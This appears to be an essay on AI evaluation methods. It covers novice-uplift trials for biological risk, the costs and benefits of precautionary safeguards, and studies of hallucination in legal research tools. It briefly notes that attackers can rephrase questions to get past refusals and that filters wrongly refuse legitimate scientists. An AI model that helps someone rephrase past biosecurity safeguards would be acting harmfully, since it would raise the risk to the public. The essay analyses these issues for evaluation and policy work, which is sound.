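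The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. On one long virology design task, novices with models had no advantage, scoring 53% compared with 58% for those without. Everyone doing that task had received the central scientific paper, which may have replaced much of the help a model could give. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

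### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site tested the extrapolation directly in a trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 (77 people) or the internet only (76 people). The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen out dangerous requests.

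For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together represent producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, set in advance, was completion of the three core tasks.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet only (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the internet group's true rate is 6.6%, the true rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

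The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the model helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

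After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A multiplier of 1.42 would raise a 30% success rate to about 43%, but a 5% rate to only about 7%. The results are compatible with no effect or even some harm, but they make a multiplier above 2.6 unlikely. The trial therefore counts against the idea that mid-2025 chatbots could turn ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't show that the chatbots gave no help.

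The trial also does not show how much help other people would get. The participants had a four-hour lesson in using AI models, and 40% of those given access to models never uploaded an image to them. An experienced biologist might ask better questions and notice wrong answers sooner. But the trial was easier than reality in other respects, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the workflow into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

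### Was it hands or advice?

People often explain such results by pointing to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions don't convey. This fits some of the evidence, since both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

But the models also gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning, one of the core tasks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a new analysis of the participants' conversations, in which SecureBio and the research institute RAND found that incorrect advice was frequent, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

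The VCT deliberately excludes general methods of molecular and cellular biology, which could partly explain why models that outscored virologists gave novices poor advice. Those methods include cell culture and cloning, two of the trial's three core tasks, so using the VCT to support a claim about the whole workflow involves construct underrepresentation. The VCT's questions also come from experts who already know which details matter, while a novice has to work out what to ask.

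How long the trial's result remains informative depends on what held the novices back. A better chatbot could change the result a lot if the main obstacle was bad advice, but would change little if it was poor manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models advise more accurately, which is a reason to repeat the trial, but better advice alone is not evidence that novices would now succeed. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

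Some newer benchmarks come closer to testing the decisions made in laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, which are messier than the images scientists select for publication. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents 20 sets of real laboratory records and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent met 40.8% of the marking criteria, with a 95% interval from 34% to 48%. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Such tests still don't measure what a person with a model can do at the bench.

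### Acting before the danger is proven

In July 2025, OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 that May because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold for concern. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own small trials, in which novices with models did notably better at tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, had contributed to that decision. Anthropic was still applying safeguards as a precaution in 2026.

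Neither company claimed that the danger was proven, so a doubtful extrapolation doesn't refute them. An example with invented numbers shows why. Let p be the probability that a model gives novices substantial help. If it does, suppose it adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack costing $2 trillion. The expected loss H is then $2 billion. Safeguards would prevent a share r of that loss, and they cost C = $10 million in engineering and lost research. They are worth having if

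p × r × H > C, or p > C/(rH).

If safeguards prevent half the loss, the threshold is 10/(0.5 × 2,000), or 1%, with the amounts in millions of dollars. Suppose the developer puts p at 20% after seeing the benchmark, and lowers it to 5% after the trial:

| Probability that the model gives substantial help | Expected saving if safeguards prevent half the loss | Expected saving if they prevent 5% of it |
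|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 million | $20 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $1 million |

If the safeguards prevent half the loss, the developer should keep them even after the trial, because they cost $10 million and save an expected $50 million. The developer can consistently keep them while saying that the model probably doesn't help novices much, but it can't say that the trial has shown the model to be safe enough to release without them. Showing that would take evidence strong enough to bring p below 1%, which a trial that would usually miss a doubling of the odds can't provide.

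Now suppose the safeguards prevent only 5% of the loss, perhaps because attackers can easily switch to an unprotected model. The threshold rises to 10%, so the fall from 20% to 5% reverses the decision, though it made no difference in the previous case. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT. Before paying for another such trial, a developer could ask whether any likely result would change its decision.

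The post also explains that benchmarks were more helpful while models scored below experts. Companies could then use the scores to help rule out danger, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much use in the laboratory. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. Reflection's version of the VCT counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that could answer the questions but refused would also score low.

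### The price of precaution

The weakness of this reasoning is that it can justify almost any restriction if the possible disaster is large enough. If H were a hundred times as large, the threshold would fall to 0.01%, and no feasible trial of novices could show that p was below that, so the evidence about novices would not affect the decision. Someone could use the same argument to restrict textbooks or search engines, and five people in the trial completed the core tasks with the internet alone.

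Precaution can also do harm, for example when a filter blocks scientists' legitimate questions. AI Frontiers argued that work on safeguards shouldn't wait for proof, since building them can take months, and proposed that companies lift the filters for researchers they have vetted. That would reduce the harm, though vetting takes time and may exclude people without well-known employers. The post published by METR separates the decision to develop safeguards from the decision to rely on them. It recommends that companies develop safeguards early, so that they can test them and reduce wrongful refusals, and also think about which results would require them to put those safeguards into reliable use.

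Developers can also study r and C, which are easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. These percentages do not directly estimate r or C. A determined attacker can rephrase a question, and Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards of the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes 149 of the test's 398 high-risk prompts as concerning legitimate research that someone could exploit. Refusing such a question from a real scientist would raise the safety score but also increase C.

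A developer also needs more evidence before release if it can't reverse the decision. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten or loosen the filters when a new trial appears. Reflection released Beam as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, so the company can't recall the copies. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning no material increase over comparable open models. A new model could meet that standard even if all the comparable models were dangerous.

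Part of Reflection's evidence was a trial in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used another open model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial couldn't measure uplift because it had no group without AI. It also involved no laboratory work and was very small. If a model enabled one user in ten to write a sound plan, a group of ten would contain no such user about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Reflection treated the trial as only one piece of evidence and has begun early laboratory trials for more capable models. Those trials could inform its next release, but Reflection can't put safeguards back on the copies of Beam that people have already downloaded.

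## Legal research tools: sound studies that do not join into one argument

Because the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out most of the laboratory trial's core tasks, the models' high scores on it would not have explained a good result in the trial. Reynolds describes the general problem. Researchers usually study one step of an argument at a time, and someone else later combines the results, so the combined argument can be unsound even when each study is sound.

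He writes the principle as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are inferences, and Warr means enough evidence for the intended use. C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference, with C₁ made first and C₂ second. The crossed arrow means that enough evidence for each inference does not guarantee enough for the combination. The weakest-link principle assumes that the inferences form a chain, and Reynolds asks whether they do. His main example comes from law.

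### "Hallucination-free" legal research

American lawyers look up statutes and past judgments mostly in two databases, Lexis (owned by LexisNexis) and Westlaw (owned by Thomson Reuters). In late 2023 and early 2024, both companies introduced AI tools that answer legal questions in ordinary language. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation. They search a database, then pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes an answer based on them.

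Language models sometimes hallucinate, or make up false information. One New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Legal research companies advertised retrieval as the remedy. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Hallucination-Free?* that neither company had published evidence for these claims, and tested them.

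The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later choose the questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general questions of law, including some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases. The rest asked for simple facts about cases or contained a false assumption. The researchers put every question to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools, and OpenAI's GPT-4 without a database. They marked the answers by hand, and another person who separately marked a sample of 48 agreed with them on 85%.

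They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said, so even an answer that cited a real case could count. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a legal test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had abolished in 2022, and linked to a real case that discussed it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused, replied with something irrelevant, or gave correct information without a source.

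| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to help, though the products also differ from GPT-4 in other ways.

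The last column, calculated from the other three, shows why the headline rate can mislead. Ask Practical Law AI appears to hallucinate no more than Lexis+ AI, but only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searches articles by the company's own lawyers instead of statutes and judgments, so it often lacked the material to answer a question.

Answer length also matters, because an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one false statement. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, a 17% hallucination rate at 219 words would become about 26% at 350 words. Length could therefore account for roughly half the difference between the two tools' hallucination rates.

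Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate how often lawyers' everyday searches go wrong. Only the companies know what lawyers usually ask. Both facts limit what anyone can conclude from the 17%, but a few clear counterexamples are still enough to disprove the advertised claim that a tool never hallucinates, however unusual the questions.

The figures are also old. The researchers ran their tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis later released a second version of its tool. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in using the study because the products it tested appear to be older versions.

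### What the companies replied

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI. According to Lerner in Law360 Pulse, a company spokesman said the researchers should have used AI-Assisted Research instead, and the researchers answered that Thomson Reuters had denied them access to it. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) criticized the study for quoting Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, as saying that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that he was talking about AI-Assisted Research. This was a fair objection, but once Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access, AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

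*Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (Artificial Lawyer, 2024) reports that Thomson Reuters then said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", whereas the researchers had found 42%. Both figures could be right, because customers may ask easier questions and the company may have counted as accurate some answers that the researchers called incomplete. Outsiders couldn't check, because the companies had not published benchmark results.

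Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, proposed the term "errors" instead of "hallucinations", which people often use only for fabrications. In that narrow sense, a tool could have almost no hallucinations and still be wrong in a tenth of its answers. It could, for example, misreport a real judgment, and the judgment's existence would be little help to a lawyer who relied on that report.

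LexisNexis also narrowed its claim. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis AI Provides Accurate Responses* explains that the company promises hallucination-free linked citations, "not perfection". Its product chief told Legal Dive that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, and that "linked" means users can check the reference through a hyperlink. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* found that LexisNexis later retitled a blog post about the tool's launch to promise "trustworthy" citations, and removed the opening paragraph that had called them hallucination-free.

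The advertising had combined two reasonable ideas, that the databases contain real law and that a model makes fewer mistakes when it reads real law than when it answers from memory. Neither idea came from checking finished answers, which can still be wrong because the search can find an overruled case or the model can misread a case that is still good law. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and faulty reasoning about the documents contributed to 61% of Westlaw's.

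### The audit of joins

Reynolds proposes an audit to detect such gaps. An evaluator describes each study by five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded, and the period the result covers. The evaluator then compares the end of one step with the start of the next, field by field. His example is a law firm that wants to rely on a developer's score for legal reasoning:

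| Field | Developer's benchmark | Law firm's intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a language model | The model with a legal database, instructions and review by a lawyer |
| Population | New questions written from the same templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's records |
| Conditions | A fixed prompt, tools and marking method | The firm's own database and review instructions |
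| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

No field matches across the two columns, although both could be described as "the model doing legal tasks". Each difference needs a bridge, which is separate evidence that the difference does not matter or that one quantity predicts the other in a known way. To bridge the outcomes, for example, a researcher could test several systems and check whether those with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective memos. Converting both outcomes to a scale from 0 to 1 would not help, because a 0.1 change in accuracy is not equivalent to a 0.1 change in the chance of a defect.

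An ability such as "legal reasoning" can't connect the studies either, because it doesn't provide a sample of cases or a recorded outcome for the next study to start from. Someone who thinks the ability explains good memos has to say what it predicts about memos and test that prediction.

The same comparison clarifies the dispute over Westlaw. Thomson Reuters' 90% and the researchers' 42% are for the same product at about the same time, but the populations differ and the definitions of the outcome may too. The complaint about Dahn's "nearly zero" concerned the object, because the quotation was about one product and the test was of another.

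Even when the fields match, the evaluator must ask whether the assumptions behind the two steps are compatible and whether the uncertainty carries over. If two studies used the same questions, or several versions of the same model, a mistake in one is likely to recur in the other, so they provide less evidence than two independent studies would.

### Three ways for studies to be related

In a chain of studies, one study's conclusion is the next study's starting point. For example, a benchmark might predict how many drafts are defective, and a second study might show how many of those defects remain after review.

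Studies converge when they independently support the same claim. For example, a benchmark and an expert's assessment could both suggest that a model reasons well about contracts. Convergence supports only the shared claim. The prejudice questionnaires gave results that matched each other but not the models' behavior.

A local study can also replace the benchmark. If a firm tests a tool on its own requests and counts the defects in the finished memos, it has direct evidence about those memos, so it doesn't need to know whether the underlying model has general legal skill. Similarly, the biology laboratory trial directly observed whether novices completed the work.

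People often describe all three as "a benchmark plus local validation", but they differ in how many systems the local study tests. If it tests only one, the benchmark score is the same for every request, so it can't explain why some memos are good and others bad. A firm that tests one tool on 400 requests has 400 observations of that tool, but only one observation of the relation between benchmark scores and memo quality. Even if the memos are good, that result doesn't show that benchmark scores predict memo quality.

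### When the studies never meet

Reynolds gives an invented example of two true findings that do not combine into one argument. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant text is supplied with the question. Lawyers who follow a written procedure catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. Someone might reason that the model is wrong 10% of the time and review removes 99% of those errors, so only 0.1% of answers would still be wrong.

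Suppose the tool's search misses a controlling case, one that decides the question, on 20% of requests. The citations in the draft are all real, so nothing in it looks wrong, and the procedure doesn't tell lawyers to run their own search. One memo in five then reaches the client with a serious defect. Both findings are still true, because the benchmark supplied the text and so never tested the search, and the review study counted only fabricated citations.

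To close the gap, the firm could have someone list the controlling cases before the tool runs, mark drafts for omissions as well as fabrications, and require reviewers to check each memo against the list.

Magesh and colleagues found that Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions. Reynolds misreads the study in suggesting that these answers show this kind of omission. "Incomplete" in the study covers refusals and answers without sources. An answer that addresses only part of the question counts as correct if what it says is right, so one that left out an important case could have counted as accurate. The study therefore does not show how often the tools omit controlling cases.

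### When the studies meet and the prediction is still wrong

The other failure is harder to notice, because all five fields match. Let B be a system's benchmark result, D whether its draft is defective, and Z whether the memo is defective after review. For drafts from the same population,

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B),

where the sum covers the possible states d of the draft. One study may estimate P(D | B), the chance of a defective draft given the benchmark result. Another may estimate P(Z | D), the chance that a defect survives review. But the formula needs P(Z | D, B), the chance of survival for drafts from systems with that benchmark result. Using P(Z | D) in its place is safe if Z is conditionally independent of B given D, which means that the benchmark result says nothing more about the memo once the state of the draft is known.

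Suppose two systems each write 1,000 drafts, and system A has the higher benchmark score. Review never adds a defect to a sound draft.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) |
| Share of defects that review catches | 40% | 95% |
| Defective memos predicted from the pooled catch rate | 16 (1.6%) | 64 (6.4%) |
| Defective memos in fact | 60 (6%) | 20 (2%) |

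Review catches 40 + 380 = 420 of the 500 defects, a pooled rate of 84%. An evaluator who applies that rate to both systems predicts that A's memos will be four times as reliable as B's, when B's are actually three times as reliable as A's. The predicted total of 80 defective memos is correct, so checking it against the firm's overall defect rate would not reveal the mistake.

This pattern could arise if A's defects are all omitted cases, B's are all invented citations, and reviewers catch 40% of omitted cases and 95% of invented citations, whichever system wrote the draft. If both studies reported each type of defect separately, readers could calculate the correct figures.

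Real tools fail in different ways. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations but only 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. The researchers also saw Westlaw state rules from overruled cases without citing those cases, so some of the claims most likely to be false are the hardest to check. The researchers did not measure how well lawyers catch each kind of error, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

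### A hypothetical law firm

Reynolds illustrates a whole audit with an invented group of employment lawyers in Ontario and invented results from their study. The group wants a tool to draft one-page memos on whether a clause about dismissal is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should have received. A lawyer will check every memo line by line.

The group takes 200 closed files for each question. Before the tool runs, two lawyers separately list the controlling authorities for each file. The tool writes one draft under normal conditions and another after someone adds irrelevant but similar cases near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two drafts, and markers who don't know the conditions score them before and after review.

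The group sets its rule in advance. It considers a use supported if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos have a serious defect, and if no final memo cites a source that cannot be found. A use is defeated if the defect rate is clearly above 3% or if any final memo contains such a citation. Any other result leaves the question unresolved.

| Hypothetical result, 200 files each | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | 95% bound on the true rate | Dead citations left | Verdict |
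|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause, normal search | 38 | 1 | At most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Dismissal clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | At most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal search | 52 | 18 | At least 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | At least 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

Under normal conditions, review reduces defects by 97% in dismissal memos but by only 65% in notice memos, so a single rate for "human review" would be wrong for both.

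The supported result covers one kind of request, with this version of the tool and this review procedure. It doesn't cover unreviewed drafts, another office or next year's version. It also leaves open whether the developer's benchmark score predicted anything, because the group tested only one tool. Deciding whether to use the tool still requires comparing it with the alternatives, such as letting it suggest searches without drafting. That choice depends on the lawyers' time and duties, and on how much they care about each kind of error.

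Reynolds calls the design deliberately demanding, but 200 files is still a small sample for a 3% limit. Only zero or one defective memo is few enough to pass. If the true defect rate were 1%, well within the limit, the chance of so few would be

0.99²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.40.

More often than not, the evidence would fail to support even a good procedure. A firm would therefore reject many useful tools if it treated "unresolved" as "unsafe", but would lose the protection it had paid for if it treated "unresolved" as "probably fine". The sensible response is to collect more files, if the tool is worth the cost.

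The same arithmetic applies to the dead citations. Finding none in 200 memos is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

### Is this already in Kane?

A defender of Kane could say that none of this is new, because Kane already requires an interpretation/use argument to be coherent and complete. Such an argument should list the assumption that one study's outcome is the next study's starting point. An evaluator who wrote out every assumption would find the missing controlling cases without a special audit.

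Reynolds agrees that his principle fills no gap in the theory. He defends the audit as a procedure for a common situation in AI, where a developer, a university and a customer each produce part of the evidence, and nobody designed the parts to fit together. Kane's algebra test, by contrast, belonged to one college, which could study the test, the remedial course and the calculus results together.

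The defence is reasonable, but the audit's value then depends on whether evaluators who use it find more faults than those who simply write out Kane's assumptions carefully. Reynolds provides no evidence on this and says researchers should compare decisions made with and without the audit.

The first stage of the audit is more likely to help than the second. A clerk can compare two descriptions and see that one study counted wrong answers and the other fabricated citations. Discovering that reviewers miss the errors of stronger systems takes knowledge of law and of how people review. The boundary between the stages also depends on how finely the evaluator describes the studies. If the outcome field had contained "omitted case" or "invented citation" instead of "defect", the second failure would have shown up as an ordinary mismatch. Reynolds accepts this and treats it as a reason to add detail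 wherever experts suspect it matters.

### Who can supply the evidence

No single organisation sees every step between a model's test result and a client's memo. The developer knows which version it tested, which prompts and questions it used, how it marked the answers, and what has changed since. Only the law firm can sample its own requests, watch its lawyers review the drafts, and find out whether an error reached a client or a court.

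The firm therefore needs the developer to tell it when the model or the search index changes, since a product can keep its name while its behavior changes. Magesh and colleagues noticed answers changing even during their study. The developer, in turn, needs reports of failures that its own tests missed. Reynolds holds developers responsible for the uses they advertise, and users for the decisions they make. If neither can test a claim, he considers that a defect in the argument.

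American lawyers have a professional duty to understand the tools they use, but in 2024 no company had given them the error rates they would need to do so. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access three times before they published, and LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated testing. Paul Weiss, a law firm with more than $2 billion in annual revenue, evaluated one AI product itself but published no figures. Smaller firms can rarely afford to run their own evaluations.

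More detailed reporting would help, because an average can hide information that researchers need for the next study. Suppose a change raises a model's score by 0.2 points on 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions and lowers it by 0.2 points on the other 50. The average stays the same, although the score on every question changed. Reynolds cites a study by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the typical comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on single questions changed by nearly seven points on average. Stable scores can also hide serious failures, if the model does badly on the same ten questions both times.

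Item-level data, which record each question, answer and mark, would let a law firm see, for example, whether a model's errors are concentrated on overruled cases. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes a common format that keeps the original question separate from the prompt the model received and records the model's settings. This covers much of what an evaluator needs for the object, conditions and outcome fields. The paper's archive holds results from 444 models on more than 160,000 questions, but these are benchmark results, so a firm would still need its own records.

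Publishing everything could let models train on the released questions and expose confidential legal files. Magesh and colleagues kept back a random half of their dataset for future tests. Reynolds suggests controlled access or independent auditors when data can't be public.

An evaluation card, a short standard summary attached to a test result, could list the five fields and where to find the detailed data. Reynolds's version also records which differences might defeat the claim, what result would count against it, and which changes require a new test. He recommends completing the card before anyone sees the final results, because otherwise an evaluator can keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes. Someone can fill in every field and still have used a poor list of controlling cases, so a completed card is not evidence in itself.

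A small firm can do less testing if it makes a narrower claim. It might check the tool against some closed files, then run it alongside normal work for a while, logging errors but not using the output. Reynolds considers this enough for a limited use, provided the firm records omitted authorities and rare failures as open questions.
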